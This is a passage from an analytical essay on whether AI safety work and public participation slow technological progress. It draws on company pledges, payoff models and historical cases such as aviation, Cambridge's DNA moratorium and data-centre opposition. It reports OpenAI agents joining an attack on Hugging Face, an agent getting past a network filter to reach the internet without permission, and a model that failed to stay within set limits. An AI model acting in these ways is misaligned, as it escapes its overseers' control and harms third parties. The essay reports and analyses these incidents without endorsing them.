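Risse acknowledges that his version isn't a strict trilemma. He defines a trilemma as three goals that nobody can fully achieve at once, but says a government could, in principle, achieve all three of his. He calls the situation a political condition, and his history of American policy supports him. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and the US kept its technological lead. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The order ended by political choice, though fifteen months is too short to show what its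 drawbacks would have been.

Risse keeps the word "trilemma" partly because other countries have to position themselves in relation to China, the US and the EU, and every choice has drawbacks. Choosing between three flawed partners is difficult, but it is not the same as having three goals that conflict.

CIP suggests that EU policy gives up progress for participation, but Risse attributes Europe's weakness to industrial constraints, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and own most of the computing power. To establish a trade-off, CIP would have to show that Europe would make more progress if it had less participation, and comparing which goals each place meets can't show that. EU policy has also changed since 2023. Chatham House reports that pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth have pushed it away from safety and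 towards competitiveness.

CIP leaves open whether the conflict comes from the nature of AI or from decisions about ownership, investment and institutions. In the first case, Fortunato writes, the only honest response is to choose which value to sacrifice and be transparent about it. In the second, voters can change those decisions. He favors the second explanation and argues that China shows public control of the infrastructure is possible, though not under democratic conditions. But three blocs that each fall short on some goal are weak evidence for either explanation, because with so few cases each could have its own unrelated reasons.

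One of Mallaby's examples also counts against his account of the US. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most capable models everywhere, and European users lost them overnight. A government that can do that has a good deal of control. But it seems to lack a rule for using it, since Mallaby points out that it left OpenAI alone although OpenAI had a similarly powerful hacking model.

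Elbaum and Mallaby's version gives the public the smallest role. It includes people as a source of anxiety for policymakers to calm, which a government could do with good advertising. Two of its goals also overlap, because innovation is one of the main ways to stay ahead of China. Mallaby's most useful addition is a proposal to relax some controls on selling advanced chips to China if China agreed to help keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. That would give up part of America's lead for safety, and he says openly that he values safety more.

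None of these writers proves that their three goals conflict, but *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) offers a proof for a narrower problem, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. According to the paper, no training method of this kind can guarantee all three of its goals: the model represents the values of diverse groups to within a margin $\varepsilon$, it withstands attempts to make it misbehave to within a margin $\delta$, and the computing needed grows only moderately as the problem gets larger.

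The first two goals resemble participation and safety, so this result is the closest thing to a formal version of CIP's trilemma, and it is pessimistic. But a limit on perfect guarantees implies little about ordinary improvement, and the paper doesn't measure how close today's models are to that limit. A model that represents people badly and is easy to trick may still have room to improve on both before it reaches the limit.

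## Whether safety slows technological progress

In CIP's first failure mode, capitalist acceleration, people give up safety for progress. They would have no reason to do so unless safety slowed progress. Evidence from leading AI companies in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped a safety pledge because it feared falling behind careless rivals, but OpenAI stopped some of its training after its own software attacked another company, which suggests that safety failures can slow progress too.

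### What safety costs and what accidents cost

Safety work takes time and money. A developer that tests a model for a month before release starts earning from it a month later, and engineers who protect its weights from theft aren't making it more capable. Some precautions also make the product worse. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some students' biology homework questions. A rival that skips these precautions may win customers whose money would have paid for the developer's next model.

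But accidents take time too. Suppose safety work delays a company by $c$ weeks, and lowers by $\Delta q$ the probability of an accident that would halt its work for $D$ weeks. On average, the safety work makes the company faster if

$$\Delta q \cdot D > c$$

Spending two weeks on safety work that cuts the probability of an accident from 30 to 10 percent saves time on average if the accident would delay the company by more than ten weeks. This calculation counts only the company's own delay, $D$. If an accident hurts strangers but doesn't delay the company, $D$ is zero, and a company that cared only about speed would do nothing to prevent it.

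The first precautions a company adds also tend to be less burdensome than later ones. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on safeguards meant to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said these came at "reasonable costs". It also cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company can therefore add a good deal of safety without losing much speed, but at some point each further precaution is more burdensome than the last.

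### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the rest moved on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors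 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The rewrite is therefore evidence of the harm a company feared a pause would do, but nobody has measured whether that fear was justified.

Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy changed less than it appeared to. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, but protection against theft by state-level hackers went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds, because they would rather a company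 be honest than make promises it won't keep. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

### OpenAI's accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI reported that it learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

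Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The pause in the training that prepares models for release lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It still began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so this accident seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

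On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

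These pauses support the accident argument, because OpenAI lost time through weak containment. But the accidents delayed OpenAI only because it decided to stop. A more reckless company could have apologised to Hugging Face and kept training. Showing that being more careful would have been faster overall would also require knowing how long better containment would have taken to build beforehand, which only OpenAI can estimate.

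The pauses may also have been a smaller sacrifice than they seem. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Training fewer models may have freed machines for paying customers.

### Slowing down on purpose

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of AI, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic took the first step on its own. Altman said OpenAI's shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for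 ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the industry to slow down for what he considers the most dangerous stretch. Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic used the time to strengthen security and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that he also wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

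Anthropic delayed the release voluntarily, without an accident prompting it, nine months after saying it couldn't promise to slow down alone. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's newly listed shares rose by about 7 percent when the market next opened. Investors may have decided that a careful Anthropic was worth more. But the price could instead have risen because the company disclosed the same day, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough, that its unreleased models had helped find a new algorithm relevant to encryption.

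Amodei's plans provide a better measure of how competition affects safety. He wants every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

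### Why the choice is harder for one firm

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, share a market worth 20 points. If they move at the same speed, each gets 10. If only one rushes, it gets 14 and the careful one gets 6. Each company that rushes also creates an expected loss of 6 points from accidents. Each company bears 3 of those points, because customers and regulators lose trust in the whole industry. In the table, A's result comes first.

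| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| **A rushes** | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, getting 11 instead of 10 if B is careful and 4 instead of 3 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by being careful.

The industry as a whole faces no trade-off here. The two companies' combined payoff is 20 if both are careful, 14 if one rushes and 8 if both rush. Any market share that one company gains by rushing comes from the other, so the only net effect of rushing is more accidents.

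Much depends on who pays for those accidents. If a company bears a share $s$ of the 6 points of harm it causes, and its rival bears the rest, then it gains 4 points of market by rushing and loses $6s$. Rushing pays only if

$$4 > 6s$$

which means that $s$ is below two thirds. A company that bears all the harm it causes will be careful even if its rival isn't. This is the case for strict liability, at least for harms that a company could afford to pay for.

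The example leaves out the benefit of getting technology sooner. If both companies rushed and this also produced more than 12 points of extra value, perhaps through earlier medicines, the industry and its customers would be better off, and safety would slow progress. The example also ignores people outside the market, whom an accident could hurt most.

A bonus of more than 1 point for being careful would reverse each company's choice. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on such a bonus. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Williams and Freund give some support for this, reporting that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,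 objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead this way, which makes others race too. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Companies could instead promise to be careful if their rivals are. Each would then be choosing between 10 and 4, and would have no reason to rush. Anthropic's current policy includes a promise like this. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay a highly capable model until its own measures match theirs. It will also delay if it is clearly ahead, for as long as it has a significant lead. The weakness is that Anthropic expects it often won't know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

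OpenAI has suggested a way to check. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with a shared yardstick called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in a test passage and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would score 4, and better models score lower. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants common standards so that careful companies don't lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

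Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it's an imperfect measure of danger. Later training on tasks can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have to agree on a test passage that none of them had trained on.

### Safety that costs little

Winter and Bullock argue that some safety policies place little burden on companies, and they mostly point to policies that help governments learn what companies are doing. Their best example is a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

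They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers, more government testing of models, and rules that regulators can update quickly. They illustrate the last point with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so the bill would not have covered it.

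Winter and Bullock acknowledge that publishing safety information can expose trade secrets, that audits take more of a company's time than reports do, and that whistleblower laws invite some frivolous lawsuits. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost of these measures and think almost any amount is worth spending.

Measures such as risk reports and audits do little to slow developers, largely because they don't stop anybody from doing anything. A report lowers risk only if someone reads it and acts on it, and an order to hold back a dangerous model would delay its developer. In his reply to Amodei, who also wants mandatory risk reports and audits, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that an unwilling company couldn't game. He adds that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California law and another that it takes more seriously.

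Winter and Bullock could answer that a government with good information can act on one dangerous model and leave the rest alone, while a poorly informed one might panic and ban too much. That is a good reason to collect the information now, although doing so only reduces the eventual trade-off between safety and progress. Winter and Bullock accept that stronger regulation could become necessary if dire risks appear.

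If OpenAI had monitored its agents well enough in July to notice the attack while it was happening, it could have stopped them and perhaps avoided the two-week pause.

### Safety rules in aviation and nuclear power

Commercial aviation grew under strict safety rules. In the 1920s, American aviation leaders asked for federal regulation because they thought flying couldn't succeed commercially while people considered it dangerous. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the government power to license pilots and certify aircraft. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and over 170,000 in 1929, although airmail contracts and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic also helped.

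Over the longer run, flying has become much safer. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, compared with one in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017. The number of passengers worldwide rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the old death rate, flights in 2019 would have killed nearly 13,000 people, or about 250 a week, and it's hard to believe that so many people would have kept flying.

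Regulation, jet engines, simulators and better navigation all made flying safer, and cheaper fares attracted more passengers. The rules applied to every airline, so none could undercut the others by skipping maintenance. In the two-firm example, rules that applied to both companies would make them careful for the same reason.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company is able to cut corners on safety. Boeing was trying to catch up with a popular new Airbus, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. Two crashes killed 346 people, US regulators grounded the plane for 20 months (about 87 weeks), and Boeing's direct costs came to roughly $20 billion. By the formula above, two more weeks of safety work would have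 saved as much time as they took, on average, if they had reduced the probability of the grounding by 2.3 percentage points.

Nuclear power, which Andreessen also cites, is the standard example of safety rules slowing progress. Winter and Bullock think it would probably have prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution if rules had not made it uncompetitive. So safety rules can help an industry grow or stop it growing, depending partly on whether companies can afford to meet them. Aviation regulators could also learn from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people at a time and correct the rules before the next one, an advantage that AI may lack.

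### Capitalist acceleration after 2026

CIP was right that market competition pushes companies to give up safety for speed, and Anthropic's February rewrite is the clearest documented case. By November the heads of two leading companies were asking for the kind of common rules that CIP had found lacking. Amodei wanted legally required audits, which the Trump administration has so far declined to impose.

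CIP attributes the failure to the camp's assumptions, but the companies' behaviour fits a different explanation. Amodei and Altman don't seem to believe safety is worth giving up. Each fears what a less careful rival would do with the time if his own company slowed down. In the two-firm example, both companies would prefer that both were careful, but they rush anyway. Better information about what people value, which is the first half of CIP's programme, wouldn't change that. The public had no formal part in any of these decisions.

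The second half of CIP's programme, which called for companies that cap what investors can earn, is more relevant. If a cap kept each company's share of the market at 10 points in the example, a company that rushed alone would get 7 points, compared with 10 if both were careful. But if it expected its rival to rush, it would get 4 points by rushing too and only 3 by being careful. A cap therefore removes the incentive to rush against a careful rival, but each company still needs some assurance that its rival will be careful, and only an enforceable agreement or a law would provide that reliably.

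Even a perfect agreement would not remove all of the trade-off between safety and progress. If every developer waited 90 days before using a new model for research, none would fall behind the others, but all would progress more slowly. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how likely and how bad the accidents would be, and the companies' own estimates of both are still uncertain.

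## Whether public participation slows technological progress

CIP says the third camp in its trilemma, shared stagnation, gives up progress for participation. Participation could slow technology because consulting people takes time and because they may refuse. Siddarth conceded at iWORD that participation takes time, giving the ten-year redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys as her example.

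### Ten years for a kidney algorithm

When a donor kidney becomes available in the US, software ranks the patients who could receive it. The old rules were wasteful. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), they gave some kidneys from young donors to old patients with few years to live, and some from old donors to young patients, who often needed another transplant later. The United Network for Organ Sharing, the nonprofit that runs the system, started rewriting the rules in 2003.

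An early plan for allocating donated kidneys was to give each one to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. David Robinson, who tells the story in *Voices in the Code*, says doctors particularly liked this idea. But it would have shut out many older patients. He also thinks it would have punished people for having had poor medical care, since kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he says the designers dropped the plan as unfair after holding public meetings.

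Their next plan matched donors and patients by age, and the federal government objected that it broke the law against age discrimination. The compromise, which took effect in late 2014, steers the youngest and healthiest kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients but still gives everyone on the list a chance.

Participation wasn't the only reason the process took a decade. A committee of surgeons meeting in private could have run into the same legal objection, and nobody knows how long they would have taken. Still, the wasteful rules stayed in force the whole time, and patients lost years of life because of the delay. Without the public meetings, though, the designers might well have kept a formula that many patients thought unjust.

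Outside pressure can also speed up change. In 2017, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung sued over the regional boundaries that determined which patients came first. The transplant network then replaced the fixed territories with a radius around each donor's hospital.

CIP wants to reduce delay by making participation cheaper. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, its research director, Zarinah Agnew, said that people see democracy as slow, bureaucratic and hostile to innovation, but that it doesn't have to be. She said CIP risks "democracy washing" as long as it depends on long, expensive in-person meetings. Siddarth added that she doesn't want everyone on Earth involved in every decision about AI, and that they don't want to be either.

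Language models could shorten the kidney process by getting through the comments quickly, but they can't settle whether a rule breaks the law or make surgeons and patients' groups accept a compromise. CIP's methods are probably fastest when a developer has already agreed to use the answer and only needs to learn what people think. CIP's exercise with Anthropic was of this kind, and the resulting model scored about as well on standard capability tests as one trained on the company's own principles.

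### Cambridge pauses genetic engineering

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some research using recombinant DNA, a promising technique that combines genetic material from different organisms, while a group of residents decided whether it was safe. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the research, but some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who liked confronting the university, held public hearings.

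According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment. It also asked for a review board. The city manager explained in a memo (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had left biologists and geneticists off the board because it would be hard to find any who hadn't already made up their minds. He appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

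According to Cambridge Day (2026), the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury. It recommended letting the research proceed under the federal guidelines with some extra restrictions. The council enacted those recommendations in February 1977 and banned experiments requiring the highest level of containment. The council had by then extended the moratorium by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, so the whole process took about seven months.

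The delay frustrated scientists and led some to work elsewhere. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complaining to MIT that Cambridge forbade work that was legal under federal rules: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT or further away until their own was ready. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, feared delays in Cambridge and took some gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

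Biogen's dealings with Cambridge are the best historical evidence for CIP's view. In 1980 Biogen, Gilbert's company, was looking for an American laboratory. One investor warned it about Cambridge's rules, and it considered cities that had none. Its finance chief preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", whereas the neighbouring cities were uncertain. When Biogen discovered that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its own ordinance, it helped to write a new one. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but resisted annual permit reviews because they would have let the city close an expensive plant in any year.

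A rival, the Genetics Institute, chose a building in Somerville, a neighboring city that had no rules because it had no academic research of this kind. About 200 residents came to a meeting in 1981, the city refused a permit and began to consider a ban, and the company gave up on the site. It met more opposition in Boston and moved to Cambridge in 1982. That year Biogen asked Cambridge for permission to expand, and nobody came to the hearing to object, although a technician had recently poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

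Scheffler concludes that local rules helped the biotechnology industry grow by making the public's reaction predictable. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had such rules. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge alone.

Regulation wasn't Cambridge's only attraction, though. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on a site near Harvard and MIT, which largely meant Cambridge whatever its rules. Jobs and taxes also won over critics. Vellucci told the Genetics Institute's chief executive privately that he wanted the company but would "roast" him in public. Californian firms grew quickly by moving to towns that scrutinized them less, so the industry could clearly grow without a process like Cambridge's. It still seems right, more narrowly, that a company may lose less from a strict rule it can plan around than from an unresolved public dispute.

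### Britain debates GM crops

In the summer of 2003, the British government held a much larger consultation, a national debate on genetically modified crops called *GM Nation?*, and got much less from it. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* estimates that there were between 400 and 700 meetings, and participants returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Because anyone could come, the organisers also ran ten small discussion groups of people who weren't already involved in the issue, to check whether the volunteers were typical.

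People who took part in the open debate weren't entirely typical of the public. Just over half of them wanted Britain never to grow GM crops. The discussion groups also opposed early commercial growing, but they favoured delay and could see benefits such as cheaper medicines. These groups met twice, two weeks apart, and by the second meeting they were more worried about the risks but also more appreciative of the medical benefits. An independent evaluation found that outright opposition among the public was probably lower than the debate suggested, though concern was widespread, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

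The government had never said how it would use the results of the debate. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that there was little public support for early commercial growing. She then approved one kind of GM maize in principle, subject to conditions, but opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because of trials that measured effects on wildlife. When an opposition MP asked what the debate had been for, Beckett answered that the advisers who proposed it had never intended "some kind of referendum" (Hansard, 2004).

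Three weeks later the maize's maker, Bayer, abandoned it. According to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, the company blamed conditions whose details the government still hadn't published, which it said meant "yet another open-ended period of delay". This happened even though the consultation had been fast. Its public meetings lasted about six weeks, and the organisers had to fight for that much time and a doubled budget.

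It is hard to say how much the debate contributed, because an informal moratorium on commercial growing was already in place and the conditions came mainly from the wildlife trials and European rules. But the episode shows that speed isn't enough. The government consulted people without giving them any power over the decision, and ended up without their consent or the crop.

### South Korea votes on two reactors

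South Korea's President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 after promising to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The builders had already spent about 1.6 trillion won and finished more than a quarter of the work. Moon suspended construction and said he would follow the recommendation of a panel of citizens.

A committee chaired by a former Supreme Court judge surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them to match the population by age, sex, region and opinion on the reactors. The panel studied the arguments for a month, and 471 members then met for three days in October. In the first survey, 36.6 percent wanted to resume construction, 27.6 percent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent voted to resume and 40.5 percent to stop. More than nine in ten panellists said they would respect the outcome even if they disagreed with it.

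Moon accepted the decision, and work resumed after a pause of about three months. The pause cost roughly 100 billion won, a little over 1 percent of the project's budget of more than 8 trillion won. Completion was later delayed by years, but the panel had little to do with that.

The panel is a strong example for CIP because it was representative, had a deadline and reached a decision. It also saved a technology that the elected president had campaigned against. But 53.2 percent of the panel wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power in general, and Moon used this to support his plan to build no further reactors.

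The Korean panel became more supportive of the technology as it learned more, while the British discussion groups became more worried. Developers therefore cannot count on an informed public to say yes. In both Cambridge and South Korea, the process ended on a known date with a decision that the authorities carried out.

### Hearings and lawsuits

The strongest evidence that participation slows progress comes from construction, where the public has had formal powers for decades and the process often has no clear end.

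The political scientists Katherine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns in eastern Massachusetts and matched thousands of speakers to voter and property records. About 63 percent of those who commented on new housing opposed it and about 15 percent supported it. The speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and longtime residents. Many people who would have moved into the new homes lived elsewhere and had no reason to attend.

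Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the inflation-adjusted cost per mile of American interstate highways more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and the price of materials explain little of the increase. Much of it came after the early 1970s, when new laws and court rulings let citizens challenge projects, and when builders began to add features such as noise barriers and longer routes around places people cared about. Brooks and Liscow call this the rise of "citizen voice". Their evidence is mostly about timing, so something else that changed in those years could have contributed.

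Lawsuits also delay technologies that many environmentalists want. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford examined 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full federal environmental review between 2010 and 2018 and found that opponents had sued over nearly two thirds of the solar projects. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours building more, looked at appeals court rulings on such reviews from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of the cases, and the rulings came an average of 4.2 years after the agency's approval.

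A system can block a great deal even if no single body is hostile. Suppose a project needs the approval of $n$ bodies, each of which independently approves a share $p$ of the projects it sees. The share that gets through all of them is

$$p^n$$

If a project needs approval from ten bodies and each approves 95 percent of projects, only about 60 percent will get all ten approvals. Cambridge had one board and one ordinance, which is a large part of why companies could accept its rules.

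CIP has a good answer to some of this. A public hearing is a poor way to learn what the public thinks, and a panel chosen like South Korea's would include the tenants and commuters whom hearings miss. But panels usually lack the legal force of hearings and lawsuits. A government that adds a panel and keeps everything else increases $n$ by one.

In the 1950s and 1960s, planners kept highways cheap partly by building them through neighbourhoods, many of them Black, whose residents couldn't stop them. The cost per mile didn't include the harm to those residents. Some of the later increase therefore paid for harm that planners had previously imposed on other people, and some was waste. Brooks and Liscow's figures can't separate the two.

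### Local opposition to data centres

AI developers now face the same powers because they need large data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Its estimate for roughly the next three months was $98 billion. Most of the money in both estimates was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked, and developers' announced budgets tend to overstate what they would have built.

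Heatmap, a news outlet covering energy and climate, made a stricter count. In January 2026 it reported that developers had cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six the year before. The cancelled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, several times as much power as the largest AI data centre operating in 2026. Heatmap was tracking about 770 planned data centres, so the cancellations amounted to about 3 percent of them. About 40 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition were eventually cancelled.

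By early February 2026, legislators in at least six states had introduced bills to pause construction. Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez then proposed a national freeze.

Residents' objections to data centres are mostly about electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland, and any effect on AI is a by-product. A developer that loses in one place can often go elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer carried on with a revised plan outside the city's control. This resembles the Genetics Institute's search for a site, except that no town has yet settled the argument over data centres as Cambridge did over biotechnology.

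A procedural mistake can block a project even when elected officials support it. In the same month, a judge in Virginia cancelled the rezoning for a vast complex of data centres near Washington because the county hadn't properly advertised the public hearing. The county's supervisors had approved the project after a hearing that lasted more than a day.

Local opposition has slowed some construction of AI infrastructure, though the cancelled projects are still small compared with what companies plan to build. If refusals spread faster than developers can find new sites, this could become the clearest case of public participation limiting AI progress, even though few of the people involved will have voted on AI.

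### Democracy and economic growth

Most of these examples measure the drawbacks of participation for individual projects. Economists have also compared whole countries, and a well-known study found that democracies have faster economic growth.

In "Democracy Does Cause Growth" (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They had to solve an awkward problem. Countries often become democratic after an economic crisis, so a simple comparison before and after the change mixes the effect of democracy with the crisis and the recovery from it. The four economists dealt with this by comparing countries whose output had followed similar paths in the previous few years. Their main equation is

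$$y_{ct} = \beta D_{ct} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \gamma_j\, y_{c,t-j} + \alpha_c + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $y_{ct}$ is 100 times the logarithm of GDP per person in country $c$ and year $t$, and $D_{ct}$ is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 otherwise. The sum controls for GDP in the previous four years. $\alpha_c$ captures everything permanent about a country, $\delta_t$ captures everything that affects all countries in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is what remains unexplained.

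They estimated that $\beta$ is about 0.79, so becoming a democracy raises GDP per person by about 0.8 percent in the first year. Because a richer country tends to stay richer the next year, the gains accumulate. The four $\gamma$ values add up to about 0.963, and the long-run effect is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\sum_j \gamma_j} \approx \frac{0.79}{1-0.963} \approx 21$$

or roughly 20 percent, spread over several decades. They found similar effects when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change. The gains seemed to come through investment, schooling and health.

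Other researchers have questioned the result. Jennifer Ruiz Pozuelo, Amy Slipowitz and Guillermo Vuletin surveyed experts on why each country had become democratic, and found no significant effect on growth among countries that had changed for reasons unrelated to the economy. Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang reanalysed the 2019 data with a different method of matching similar countries, and found little effect from becoming a democracy but a clear loss from reverting to autocracy. The most cautious reading is that democracy doesn't make countries poorer, but that losing it might.

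This gives CIP's position only limited support. Elections and civil liberties are very different from a citizens' panel on language models, and a country with competitive elections may still have a planning system that takes ten years to approve a railway. GDP also differs from progress as the whitepaper defines it. A 2017 study by Yanyan Gao and colleagues came closer to that definition by counting patents and their citations in 156 countries. It found that democratic countries innovated more, but that becoming a democracy had no direct effect on innovation. That result supports neither a trade-off nor the idea that participation produces progress.

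Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a different argument in *Power and Progress*. They say technology can develop in many directions, and that groups with enough power to resist its owners help choose the direction. One of their examples is renewable energy, which developed faster because people objected to fossil fuels. Public pressure led governments to subsidise renewables and to tax or restrict their competitors, companies invested, and solar panels became much cheaper.

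This suggests that a single measure of speed leaves out much of what participation does. If residents force a company to build a data centre with its own clean power supply, AI may advance slightly more slowly and energy technology slightly faster. One weakness of the argument is that people who push for a new direction may choose badly, and the successes Acemoglu and Johnson cite are easier to recognise in hindsight. The argument also offers little to someone who objects to every direction.

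### If people want to go slower

People may want AI to develop more slowly. When Gallup asked Americans to choose in the spring of 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 percent wanted to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. Five percent favoured fast development with little regulation.

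These are easy answers when people don't have to give anything up. Gallup's question mentions safety, which hardly anyone opposes, but not the medicines or wages that slower development might delay. In the same survey, nearly four in five said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, which would be hard to achieve if the US slowed down alone. Polls also record first reactions, and the South Korean panel's views changed a good deal in a month. Still, the 2025 margins were wide, and the Reuters/Ipsos poll of late 2026 found similar worry about technology companies.

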